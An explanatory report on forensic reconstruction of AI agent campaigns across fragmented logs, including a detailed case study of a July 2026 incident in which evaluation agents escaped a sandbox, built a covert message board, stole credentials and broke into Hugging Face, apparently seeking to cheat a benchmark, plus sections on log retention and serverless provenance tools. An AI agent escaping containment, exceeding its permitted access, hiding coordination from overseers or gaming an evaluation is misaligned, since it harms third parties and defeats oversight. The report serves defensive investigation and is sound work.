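# Reconstructing one AI agent campaign from fragmented logs across many systems

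## What a campaign leaves behind, and why agents make it hard to piece together

Campaign reconstruction turns scattered computer records into an account of one long operation that covers what happened, in what order, why, and who did it. Investigators have long done this after break-ins by human hackers, and since 2025 they have also had to do it for operations that AI agents carry out. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent against about thirty organizations, and judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Agents did 80 to 90% of the work, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. By October 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group had published advice for companies on how to recover from intruders who use ready-made agent frameworks (*ARTEX and Friends*, 2026).

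### The records

The smallest piece of evidence is an event, which is one recorded action, such as a command, a login or an API call (a request from one program to another). A log is the time-ordered list of events that one system keeps. NIST's *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023), a draft from the US standards agency, defines a log as "a record of events that occur within an organization's computing assets", so a log in this sense doesn't cover events outside the organization. Telemetry is the wider term for all the records that systems produce about their own activity.

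The contents of a log entry depend on the system. CyberDefenders' *Event Log* explains that the activity log on Amazon's cloud records who called which API, from which address, when, and whether the call succeeded. A firewall records only which connections it allowed or denied, and neither log has a field for the reason behind a call or connection.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Given a request, it chooses a step, carries it out with a tool, reads the result and then chooses the next step. A transcript is the record of one run, including the messages, tool calls, results and sometimes the agent's reasoning. A campaign is a set of actions, possibly by many agents, that serve a common objective.

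An invented example with three companies shows how little of a campaign's record any one party holds. Alder runs an online shop, Birch rents out computers by the minute, and Cedar lets anyone post a short text note. Together they have six log lines from one night.

| Line | Held by | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Birch | 02:14:07 | Customer 7730 started sandbox sb-41, address 203.0.113.8 |
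| 2 | Alder | 02:14:31 | Account build-bot, login refused, from 203.0.113.8 |
| 3 | Cedar | 02:15:20 | Note k9f2 created, from 203.0.113.8 |
| 4 | Alder | 02:15:52 | Account build-bot, login accepted, from 198.51.100.23 |
| 5 | Cedar | 02:16:10 | Note k9f2 read, from 198.51.100.23 |
| 6 | Alder | 02:30:00 | Account build-bot, customer table copied, from 192.0.2.5 |

None of the three companies knows everything that happened. Somebody used AI agents to try to get into Alder's systems. One agent, running in the sandbox (a sealed-off temporary machine) at Birch, tried a password, failed, and posted a note at Cedar listing what it had tried. A second agent, on a machine somewhere else, read the note, tried a different password and got in. Alder's own backup, which runs every night at 2:30 a.m. under the same account, copied the customer table, and neither agent was involved.

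The sandbox is ephemeral compute, meaning containers, sandboxes and functions that the platform deletes after seconds to hours. By morning Birch has deleted sb-41 and everything on its disk, so the first line of the table is the only remaining record of it. Trust boundaries separate the companies, marking the points where one party's control and visibility end and another's begin. Alder can read its own three lines of the table but has no right to see the other three.

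### Four questions

Even with all six lines on the table, an investigator has four separate things to find out.

Here the investigator can work out which events belong together by following shared identifiers, values that appear in two sets of records and can be used to join them. The first address connects the sandbox to the refused login and to the posting of the note. The note's name connects its posting to its reading, and the second address connects the reading to the successful login. Together, these links connect five of the six lines, across all three companies.

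Investigators have to work out the order of events and which events caused others. Cedar's clock runs thirty seconds fast, so the logged times show the second agent logging in eighteen seconds before it read the note that helped it. Correcting the clock restores the order, but order alone doesn't establish cause. For example, the nightly backup ran after the break-in but wasn't caused by it.

No log line records what goal the actions served. An investigator who counts the backup as part of the campaign will conclude that the intruder came for customer data. Without the backup, the lines show only that somebody wanted to get in and did, which is compatible with many purposes.

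Birch can name customer 7730, but that doesn't establish who was responsible. The customer may be the culprit, an employer whose test went wrong, or the victim of a stolen account. The model's vendor may know more. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) therefore proposes a method for tracing agents in which the investigator places content in the agent's path and each vendor searches a narrow window of its own logs for that content.

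These questions are easy to confuse, partly because the field uses "attribution" for several of them. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes attribution as linking evidence to "a responsible actor, campaign, or technique". But an investigator can be sure that a thousand events form one campaign without knowing who ordered it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues list these as separate basic questions for defenders: whether an incident is isolated or part of a campaign, and who is responsible and under whose authority the agent acts.

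Responsibility for an agent's actions also comes in degrees. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, sort these actions by whether the user directly instructed them, the agent derived them from an ambiguous instruction, or the agent started them by itself, with a further category for actions whose origin nobody can determine. Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents are involved. If three agents each send out a copy of the same secret file, removing any one of them would not prevent the harm, so none is responsible under the familiar test of whether the harm would have happened but for that party's act. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording what groups of agents do, therefore requires a graded measure of responsibility that remains informative in such cases.

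### Two ways to get a link wrong

A false link connects events from different processes, and a missed link is a failure to connect events from the same one. To see the consequences of each, suppose Cedar withholds its records and the refused and accepted logins come from different addresses, so that only the account name connects them.

If an investigator decides that a shared account name is too weak to link two logins, Alder blocks the first address, closes the case, and leaves an intruder logged in from the second. If the investigator accepts the account name as a link, they correctly join the two logins but also attribute the nightly backup to the intruder, and Alder wrongly tells its customers that their data was stolen. Missed links tend to leave intruders in place and victims uncounted, while false links lead people to investigate harm that never happened or accuse the wrong party.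 A looser rule for what counts as a link reduces missed links but produces more false ones.

False links are more dangerous than missed ones because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of events. Six events form 15 possible pairs, while eight thousand form about 32 million. If nearly all of those pairs are unrelated, a rule that errs once in a million pairs still produces around 32 false links. Any one of them can merge two separate groups, because it joins everything connected to either event. A missed link is often harmless by comparison, because a group held together by several connections stays together without one of them. It splits the group when it was the only connection between two parts, as Cedar's note was.

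*HunterAgent* (2026) shows both mistakes on the same evidence, an intrusion in which the attacker had destroyed the records of the middle steps. Tools that follow only recorded causes stopped at the gap. An unconstrained language-model agent joined the two ends directly, through a step that the operating system does not permit. The paper's own system proposed intermediate steps, found a surviving record that supported one of them, and labelled another as a lead for investigators to pursue. The example is a showcase for the paper's own tool, so it doesn't show how often the other methods fail. The labelling is still worth copying, because it lets investigators fill a gap with a guess without mistaking it for a finding.

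### What changes when agents act

Speed is the most obvious difference. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes more than ten campaigns tracked between July and September 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In each, an attacker gained a first foothold and then handed the work to an agent. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports from the research that the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds under human control and 1.4 seconds once the agent took over. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, and another campaign passed 8,000 over twelve days.

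An agent's speed produces more log entries and makes timestamps less reliable for putting them in order. If two companies' clocks differ by three seconds, a human's commands, about twenty-four seconds apart, will usually still fall into the right order. An agent can issue two commands within those three seconds, so the timestamps may put them in the wrong order.

Part of the volume comes from failed attempts. The best documented case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by agents that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events. The company concluded that agents let an attacker try more paths and replace failed ones faster, and that they leave defenders with more evidence to interpret (quoted in Willison, 2026). Failed attempts make it harder for an investigator to find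 the steps that did damage, but they also help show what the attacker wanted. In one of the campaigns that Unit 42 tracked, an agent tried five different ways of gaining higher privileges, one after another, which is stronger evidence of the attacker's aim than a single success would be.

Agents also work in parallel. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which a human attacker set the objectives and several agents did in under ten hours what would normally take human teams about two weeks. The investigators found parallel calls to multiple AI agents, and structured text files that carried information between agents and from one session to the next. In the logs of such an operation, neighbouring lines may belong to different agents doing different tasks, so the step that led to a given action can be hundreds of lines earlier or in a file on another machine.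 The note at Cedar is a small example of this, though to Cedar it looked like an ordinary customer posting ordinary text.

Agents also move between systems. In another of the Unit 42 campaigns, an agent used stolen credentials to move from a Linux server to a Windows server, and was planting files there within two minutes. An investigator following it has to switch to a different kind of log with different fields. If the agent also changes address and account, the identifiers that would link the two logs change too.

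Agents also weaken some older ways of linking attacks. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recall that Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame, three pieces of malware that had seemed independent, were linked by reused code. Worms and other conventional automated attacks run the same routine on every machine they reach, so one recognized sample exposes the rest. Agents can write new code for each target and divide the work among models from different companies. A campaign against the Mexican government, for example, combined Anthropic's Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Anthropic had a broad view of the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers ran it through Anthropic's own product. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that advantage to erode, and the Mexican case offers some support for their forecast.

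### What becomes easier

In every campaign that Unit 42 tracked, agents put section headers in their commands and over-explained their code in comments, and in more than half they left step-by-step reasoning in their scripts, according to Faisal. These habits make it fairly easy to tell that an agent was at work. They are much weaker evidence of who was running the agent, because unrelated attackers may use the same model and get the same style from it. Treating that style as an attacker's signature would likely produce false links.

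A transcript is far more valuable. Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs as an agent, and compared the computer's disk before and after each action to find what traces remained. They call session transcripts "the single richest forensic artifact in the system". Each tool call has an identifier that the matching result repeats, along with a time and a mark for errors, and each entry points to its parent, so an investigator does not have to infer which result followed from which command. If the transcript includes the agent's reasoning, it may also show how the agent interpreted a request and why it picked a particular tool, which firewall and login records cannot show.

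Some model providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the file on disk may not contain the original. The full text the model was given at each step is not preserved either. Rerunning the agent cannot establish why it acted as it did the first time, because a model can respond differently to identical inputs.

The transcript may also be beyond investigators' reach, held by the attacker or the attacker's model provider. Investigators sometimes obtain it by luck. In a campaign that Unit 42 reported in July 2026, the attacker's agent accidentally published its working directory on the internet, and researchers recovered target lists, command history and the AI's attack logs, according to Breached.Company. They had not detected the operation by any other means, although the attacker had tried to exploit more than 460 targets, according to IT Brew.

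### The order of work

Investigators first collect the records, which is urgent with ephemeral compute because the platform will delete the machine whether or not anyone has copied them. Next they put the events in order, correcting for clocks that disagree. They then link the events through shared identifiers and, where a computer has recorded which process started which, through a provenance graph, a map of what affected what and when. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, name the human effort involved and the complexity of the problem as the two things that have held such graphs back in forensic work.

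Investigators then interpret the linked events, asking what they were for and who is responsible for them. Gruber and Hilgert keep this step strictly separate from the earlier ones. They first reconstruct the agent's actions to produce a record of what it did and when, then use that record for attribution without adding new evidence to it. This separation helps prevent an investigator who has settled on data theft as the motive from mistaking a nightly backup for part of the theft.

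Checking is the last step, and it usually sends investigators back to the first. They test each link against records that weren't used to make it, and estimate coverage, the share of the campaign's real activity that the recovered records contain. At Alder, checking the previous night's log would have been enough, because the customer table was also copied that night, at half past two.

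## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, seen from each party's records

In July 2026 several companies each had part of the record of one campaign, much as Alder, Birch and Cedar did. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had broken into its systems but not whose agents they were. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but didn't know about the break-in. The intrusion ended on 13 July, but the two companies didn't find out until 20 July that they were probably investigating the same incident.

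### The intrusion in brief

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It intended the agents' sandboxes to have no internet access, but the agents could install software from Artifactory, an internal package service. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first escape of July to 00:06 on the 8th, when agents reached a public bug-tracking website. (All times here are in UTC.) That afternoon, agents started a message board inside Artifactory, writing messages as folder names.

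On 9 July agents broke into a container, a sealed-off environment for running a program, on the cloud platform Modal. A Modal customer was using it to run CyberGym, a test similar to ExploitGym. The container had open internet access, and the agents launched the rest of the campaign from it. That evening they found a leaked credential for an account at a storage provider, which OpenAI calls only Organization 1, and began storing files there. The next morning an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board.

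The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. At 04:38 a Hugging Face server processed a dataset that an agent had built to make the server reveal its settings, including credentials. At 16:07 an agent first ran a command on one of the servers that process datasets. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They downloaded private test data on 12 July and source code early on 13 July, apparently looking for a way to cheat on ExploitGym. Hugging Face cut off their access later that day.

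### Who held which records

No party's records covered the whole route. The detailed published accounts come from the two ends of the campaign, so the rows below for Modal, its customer, Organization 1 and the public web services are inferences from what the agents did there.

| Party | Records it held | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Transcripts of the agents' runs, including their reasoning; the contents of Artifactory, including the message board; alerts from its own security monitoring | What happened inside other companies' systems, except where a result came back to an agent |
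| Hugging Face | Logs from its dataset servers, containers and API; later, some of the agents' logs from the container on Modal | Who ran the agents, which model they used, and what they had done before reaching that container |
| Modal | Activity on its platform under one customer's account | Whether the commands in the container came from the customer or an intruder |
| Modal's customer | Requests and test submissions sent to its CyberGym application | Who was sending them, and what the senders did elsewhere |
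| Organization 1 | Uploads to one user's account, with names and times | That the uploader was not the account's owner, and what the files were for |
| Public web services | Separate requests, such as one to store a piece of text or take a picture of a web page | That the requests belonged together, and who was behind them |

Hugging Face's best evidence came from a container on Modal, outside its own systems. The container had no direct network path to Hugging Face's servers. Agents sent in their commands through datasets and collected the output from other datasets, so Hugging Face's own logs mostly showed a customer's data going in and out. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the container and then matched them with its platform logs, according to the summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) quoted by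 Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The 17,613 actions in its reconstruction come from that work.

OpenAI had the opposite problem, because its records of the campaign were unusually full from the first day but contained more material than anyone was reading. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, later sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a store of about 20 million files and folders in the part of Artifactory that held the main message board. About 1.2 million of these were pieces of the agents' messages and files. The team also received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI had selected the first batch partly by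 searching for mentions of Hugging Face's domain. Such a search would presumably have worked on 12 July too, if anyone had had a reason to run it.

Part of the record was public all along. HiddenLayer, a security company that watches public sites for threats, found two repositories that the agents were using as a dead drop, a place where one party leaves material for another to collect. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* lists 547 objects. The company, which was not a victim, a host or the operator, retrieved 510 of them, including the agents' tools, the output of their commands and stolen files.

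Two parties' records can also give different times for the same step. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the first command Hugging Face recovered that had full control of an outside sandbox came at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI puts the first code execution in the Modal container at 08:30 that day and the first confirmed full control at 11:34. The container's logs may have recorded attempts that OpenAI didn't find in its own records, or the companies may have counted different things as control. Either way, an investigator with only OpenAI's chronology could date the launch point several hours too late.

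### The signals nobody joined

OpenAI staff saw parts of the problem three times before the July campaign began. Agents had been leaving notes for one another in Artifactory since 12 May, when one asked whether anybody had a file missing from its task. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed message-board activity and some forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not report what the team concluded or whether it told the security staff.

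On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries one network port after another to see which services answer. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognized that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other machines. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason, but the sweep may have looked harmless because it was roughly what one would expect from an agent taking a hacking test. The evening before, agents had obtained an administrator's token for Artifactory and used it to create two administrator accounts.

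The third signal was an outage late on 4 July, when so many agents were using Artifactory that it stopped working. The next day, responders found an unauthorized account and plugins that could run commands. They concluded that somebody had compromised the service at administrator level. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version on 6 July. OpenAI also reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

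This was a thorough response to a hacked server. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board, or did not grasp what it meant, although the responders of 27 June had described it a week earlier. The division that mattered here was between teams in one company. Artifactory appeared in all three signals, and the board in at least the first two. Anyone who had compared the signals would have had good reason to ask what the agents were telling one another.

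The fix removed one flaw and the messages on the old server, but it didn't stop the behavior. The earliest runs in METR's set of transcripts began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and roughly three hours later agents were back on the internet. Some of the agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the earlier board existed. If that training explains why the idea recurred, as OpenAI suggests, then the model itself is part of the connection between May and July, and searching for shared account names or addresses would not reveal that part.

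OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Hindsight can also make separate events look connected. On 26 May, agents with internet access used six exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this activity to the campaign, and attributes it to an unrelated research workload. An investigator working backwards from July could easily take it for the campaign's first act, because the target was the same, the method was similar and the agents came from the same company. METR did not check OpenAI's finding, because the period that OpenAI set for METR's investigation began on 26 June.

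### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July. By then it had cut the agents off, and according to METR, it had contacted Modal on 13 July to get them locked out of the container. The disclosure described the route into the data-processing system in general terms and included no account names, addresses or other indicators that readers could look up in their own logs. Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the attack, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards broken or one that anybody can download.

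OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. This was a sensible question from a company that thought it might be a victim, but it gave neither side a reason to compare evidence about the attacker. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, dates the contact to 16 July. OpenAI's later written report dates it to 17 July.

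The discovery of the link began elsewhere, at 12:03 on 19 July, when a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual API calls associated with Artifactory. Responders traced the calls to ExploitGym. By then, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. That activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI saw no sign that day that the two were related. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37.

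They also looked into how agents had taken over Artifactory and found that an earlier run had used a file stored publicly at Organization 1. Analyzing the file led them to the account that held it, which the agents had used as outside storage. The files the investigators preserved from that account included credentials for Hugging Face.

On 20 July OpenAI therefore contacted Hugging Face again, this time to have the credentials rotated (replaced so that the old ones stop working). Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them while responding to the intrusion. It also said that its investigation had turned up OpenAI's Artifactory hostname (the server's network name) and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably involved, and announced this publicly on 21 July.

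Hugging Face may have had the hostname in its files for days, though OpenAI doesn't say when it turned up. The name of an internal server may mean nothing to an outsider. OpenAI would have recognized it at once but had no access to the evidence that contained it.

### What each match was worth

Credentials of this kind are normally long random strings, so two investigations wouldn't arrive at the same ones by chance. The rotation alone would have been weak evidence, because Hugging Face had also begun replacing secrets as a precaution. It was stronger evidence because, by OpenAI's account, Hugging Face had detected an attacker taking these two. But two different attackers could have had the same credentials. The agents had found their first Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where anyone else could have found them, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether these two came from there or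 from inside Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI concludes only that the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating one incident.

The hostname, unlike the credentials, pointed to a particular organization. An outsider has little reason to know the name of OpenAI's internal package server, let alone to leave it behind while attacking another company. But OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, so the name could have appeared in its ordinary traffic without indicating an attack. An intruder inside OpenAI could also have copied the name, or someone could have planted it to incriminate OpenAI. Its value as evidence depends on where Hugging Face found it, for instance in the attacker's files or in a list of visitors, and OpenAI doesn't say where that was.

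The Organization 1 account showed that both trails led to the same store of files. OpenAI had traced an attack on its own package service to the store, while Hugging Face had found it in a separate investigation. The match does not prove that the same user was behind both trails, because the agents had found the account's credential in a public archive of leaked text, and others could have used it to log in.

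Together the three matches were much stronger evidence than any one of them, though weaker than three independent matches would have been. OpenAI found the credentials inside the Organization 1 account, and a stranger who came across that storage could have taken them from there. The stranger could perhaps have found the hostname there too, since the agents also used the account to store material for their attacks on Artifactory. This is far-fetched, because the stranger would also have had to attack Hugging Face during the same few days, but the matches alone didn't rule it out. OpenAI's 20 July judgment of "likely related" therefore seems about right.

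The agents' own transcripts of the attack then left little doubt. The most convincing detail is that when Hugging Face shut the intruders out on 13 July, some of the agents still running at OpenAI noticed that their Hugging Face credentials had stopped working. METR quotes one agent reporting this on the message board. Activity levels also match. Messages on the board peaked on 11 July, and Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an online replay of the actions it recovered, shows a spike on the same day. The shared peak would be weak evidence on its own, since a weekend attack by somebody else could have produced one.

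### From "an autonomous agent" to about 700

The public learned this in stages between 16 and 28 July. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system", and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still named no operator on 20 July. OpenAI's announcement the next day named one. Hugging Face's timeline of 27 July reported thousands of actions but still referred to "the agent" in the singular, and did not name the company that hosted the launch point. Willison identified it as Modal a day later.

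*OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Modal's chief technology officer confirmed on 29 July that the agent had compromised an account at Modal. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports compromised accounts at four services. At Modal, the agents had broken into one customer's application, which according to OpenAI required no login. Modal says that its platform and the isolation between its customers were not compromised, so Stanciuc's headline about a second breached company overstates the evidence.

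METR reported on 26 August that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% ran on OpenAI's internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

Hugging Face could hardly have reached that number from its own evidence. It noticed early on that the actions came from many short-lived sandboxes, but the agents shared credentials, copied one another's methods and worked through the same container, so hundreds of them could look like one very active intruder. OpenAI had a separate transcript for each run, and METR could trace messages on the board back to the runs that wrote them. METR's figure is still an estimate. Some of the 700 may have taken part only briefly, and METR left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack.

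## What each system records and what disappears with short-lived machines

Most investigators, like Hugging Face, start with plenty of server logs and few or no transcripts. How much they can reconstruct depends on which records exist and how long they last.

### One theft in eight kinds of record

In an imaginary intrusion, an agent has gained control of a container where a company processes uploaded files. In one step, it reads a cloud key from a file there and uses the key to download a document from the company's cloud storage. Eight kinds of record could hold some trace of this step. The retention periods below are typical defaults, which customers can often extend.

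| Record | What one entry contains | What identifies the actor | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system audit | A program starting or a file opening, with the time and outcome | User number and process number | Until newer entries overwrite it; standard Linux settings keep about 40 megabytes |
| Kubernetes audit (Kubernetes is software that manages containers) | A request to Kubernetes, its target and the result | User or service-account name, address | No entries at all until an administrator sets a logging policy |
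| Cloud control plane, such as Amazon's CloudTrail | An API call, its settings and the outcome | Account or role, key identifier, address | 90 days on CloudTrail |
| Identity and tokens | A login or the issue of a token | User name, session identifier | 7 or 30 days on Microsoft's Entra, depending on the plan |
| Network and proxy | Two addresses, two ports and the amount of data; a proxy can add the web address | Source address | Whatever the company chooses; many cloud networks log nothing until the customer asks |
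| Hosted service | An action inside the service, such as a change to a project | Account name or token | 180 days for GitHub's audit log, but 7 for its entries on copying code |
| Model provider | A request to the model and the answer | Customer account, API key | Often about 30 days; some business contracts rule out any storage |
| Agent transcript | A message, tool call or result | Session identifier | Until somebody deletes the file or the machine |

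The operating system can record that a process opened the key file, but only if someone has configured it to watch that file, because a busy machine opens too many files to log them all. Use of the key shows up in other logs. Elastic, a security software company, matched the published steps of the Hugging Face intrusion to the records that could reveal them. Monitoring on the machine can show an intruder collecting credentials, while Kubernetes and cloud audit logs can show the intruder using them. The agents at Hugging Face asked Kubernetes what their stolen account could do and asked Amazon's cloud whose credentials they had. Both requests are API calls, and each can leave its own log entry.

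The actor field in such an entry may contain the name of the victim's own software instead of the attacker's. Code running inside a hijacked program has that program's permissions. Elastic warns that its commands may therefore look like the work of a legitimate service account (an account that belongs to a program instead of a person).

CloudTrail also does not log downloads of individual files by default, and customers must pay extra to log them. It does record changes to a storage area and checks on who holds a key, so an investigator with the default settings could see the agent testing the key but have no record of it downloading the stolen document.

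Identity logs record the login and little after it. A session token is a value that a program sends with each request to show that its user has already logged in. Okta, a company that runs login systems, studied the trade in stolen tokens and API keys for AI accounts, and notes that thieves can often reuse them without a normal login. The identity log then contains only the rightful owner's login, perhaps from days earlier.

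A network log would show that the container contacted the storage service and roughly how much data came back. Encryption hides the document's name unless a proxy decrypts the traffic, and if many containers share one outgoing address, the log may not show which one made the request. The model provider's log might record the agent's decision to take the document. But if the agent wrote a script that ran for the next three hours, that log would include the script but not its effects, unless the agent reported them back.

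The transcript comes closest to recording the whole step. *Lab Notes* (2026) describes the transcripts that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes by default for every run. Each record includes the time, the tool, the exact command, its full output and the folder it ran in. Finding every transcript takes some care because the command-line and desktop versions of Claude Code keep separate stores, according to IRFlow's forensic tool documentation, *AI Query History and AI App Artifacts*.

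Even a complete transcript records only what was returned to the agent. A program the agent started in the background can keep running without adding anything to the transcript. agentdfir, an open-source investigation tool, therefore compares transcripts with operating-system records as a "second witness". The comparison also helps when a transcript is wrong about which command ran, as METR found in parts of some of the July transcripts.

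### What goes when the machine goes

When a platform deletes a container, it also deletes the files written inside it, the contents of memory, the list of running processes and any log on the local disk. The image, which is the template the container started from, usually survives. An investigator can therefore see what the container looked like before the intruder arrived, but not what the intruder added. Kubernetes also keeps brief records of containers starting and crashing, but deletes them after an hour by default.

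Suppose the container in the imaginary theft is gone by morning and nobody sent its audit records elsewhere. The cloud log still shows that a person or agent used the key, but the investigator can no longer tell whether they got it from the container or from a leak somewhere else months earlier.

Even the records that survive can be ambiguous, because platforms reuse addresses, names and numbers. In the earlier example, an agent in Birch's sandbox tried to log in at Alder from the address 203.0.113.8. If Birch had given that address to another customer at 02:20, a connection to Alder at 02:25 would have come from somebody with no part in the intrusion. Only Birch's record of who had the address at each moment could distinguish the two customers, and a clock error could still put an event on the wrong side of the change. Birch has to keep that record for as long as other platforms keep logs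 containing the address. If Alder keeps its logs for a year and Birch keeps its assignments for a week, the address in Alder's log can't be matched to a customer for the remaining 51 weeks.

Hostnames also become ambiguous when a replacement machine takes the old one's name. Process numbers are even more ambiguous, because each container normally numbers its processes from 1 and a single machine reuses numbers once it runs out. Identifying a process therefore requires its start time and container identifier as well as its number.

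### Saving the history of a function

Cloud functions are the extreme case of short-lived compute. They are small programs that the platform starts when a request arrives, and they often finish within milliseconds. They are called "serverless" because customers never manage a server. Drawing on industry surveys, Shabtai (2024) notes that it is also hard to trace an action back to its root cause, because web requests, API calls, emails and automatic rules can all start a function.

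*ALASTOR* (Datta, Polinsky and colleagues, 2022), the best-known attempt to solve this, describes a system that gets the evidence out before the container disappears. A collector inside each container records system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. A proxy in the same container decrypts and records web traffic. The collector matches each web request to the process that sent it by checking which network port each process was using. From these records it builds a small provenance graph, labelled with the identifier of the request that started the function.

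A service outside the containers fetches these small graphs at regular intervals, and each container sends any remaining data before shutting down. The service joins the graphs using the platform's records of which address belonged to which container and where each request went. It keeps deleted containers in the combined graph and marks them as terminated. Some earlier tools instead saved space by discarding the activity of finished processes if it had no effect on the system's present state. On a platform where every process finishes almost at once, that rule could delete the record of an attack.

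Datta and colleagues tested ALASTOR on a demonstration online shop made of 13 functions, in which they had planted a weakness. Their attack took two requests. The first left a script in a container, which the platform then kept ready for reuse. The second ran the script and copied credit card data. Epsagon, a commercial monitoring tool, drew the same diagram for the attack as for an ordinary purchase. It also recorded that one function had taken 116 milliseconds instead of about 2, but that looks more like a slow database than a theft. ALASTOR's graph linked the two requests through the script file and showed the connection to the card database. Because the researchers already knew what to look for, the test doesn't show how easily an investigator would find the attack in the graph.

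ALASTOR drops failed system calls, which rarely explain how an attack succeeded. In an investigation of an agent, this would lose some of the best evidence of what the agent was after. A container that crashes may also lose everything recorded since the previous collection, because it may not have time to send those records.

Later systems changed where recording happens and how fine-grained it is. *DisProTrack* (Satapathy, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) moved part of it into the kernel, the core of the operating system, and added a way to shrink the logs. *ERINYES* (Xi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes attacks request by request. Xi, Wan and colleagues write that one problem with existing serverless methods is "dependency explosion", in which one item in the graph appears to depend on nearly everything before it. Datta and colleagues had argued that functions are too short-lived to suffer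 from this. Container reuse may explain the disagreement, because a container that has served thousands of requests has a long history even if each request was brief.

### What an agent leaves on a disk

An agent leaves much more behind on a machine that survives. Gruber and Hilgert's study of the personal assistant OpenClaw is the most detailed inventory so far, although they examined only the disk of one Linux virtual machine, not memory or network traffic. Besides the transcripts, they recovered the agent's settings, its notes to itself, files that users had sent it, the history of its scheduled tasks and credentials for its model provider. OpenClaw also keeps older copies of its settings, which let them estimate how the agent was set up on a given date.

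OpenClaw keeps these traces for very different lengths of time. When a user deletes a session, it only renames the transcript, so the contents stay on the disk. At startup, it deletes running logs more than 24 hours old, so an investigator who restarts OpenClaw to look around can destroy evidence. If the main agent starts sub-agents to handle parts of a task, OpenClaw by default keeps its register entry for each one for at most about an hour, though the sub-agent's transcript often remains.

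Gruber and Hilgert could often use the transcripts to trace a request through the agent's reasoning to the command it ran. The full text that the model received is harder to rebuild, because OpenClaw adds notes and memory files to the user's request, and these change over time. The transcript records the agent's own edits to these files, but not changes the user made by hand. OpenClaw's session index file sometimes lists the tools available to the model, but that information does not reliably last. The running logs also contained tool lists, but those entries do not name a session, so an investigator has to match them to sessions by time.

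A model's recorded reasoning is weak evidence even when a provider returns more than a summary. Gruber and Hilgert cite research in which models often failed to mention what had shaped their answers. METR could read the raw reasoning of the July agents because OpenAI had both made and run the models. An investigator with a seized laptop will rarely have that access.

Sub-agent transcripts label incoming instructions as coming from the "user", even when the main agent wrote them. Someone who reads only a sub-agent's transcript could therefore blame a person for an idea that originated with the main agent. The session identifiers usually lead back to the main agent, provided its records still exist.

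Missing traces are also hard to interpret. Given the same request for a reminder, OpenClaw created a scheduled task in some runs and edited a notes file in others, so the lack of a scheduled task doesn't prove that nobody asked for a reminder. Other agents may leave fewer traces. Gruber and Hilgert note that an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's software for building groups of agents, recovered neither reasoning nor structured records of tool calls.

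### A thousand sessions from an attacker's server

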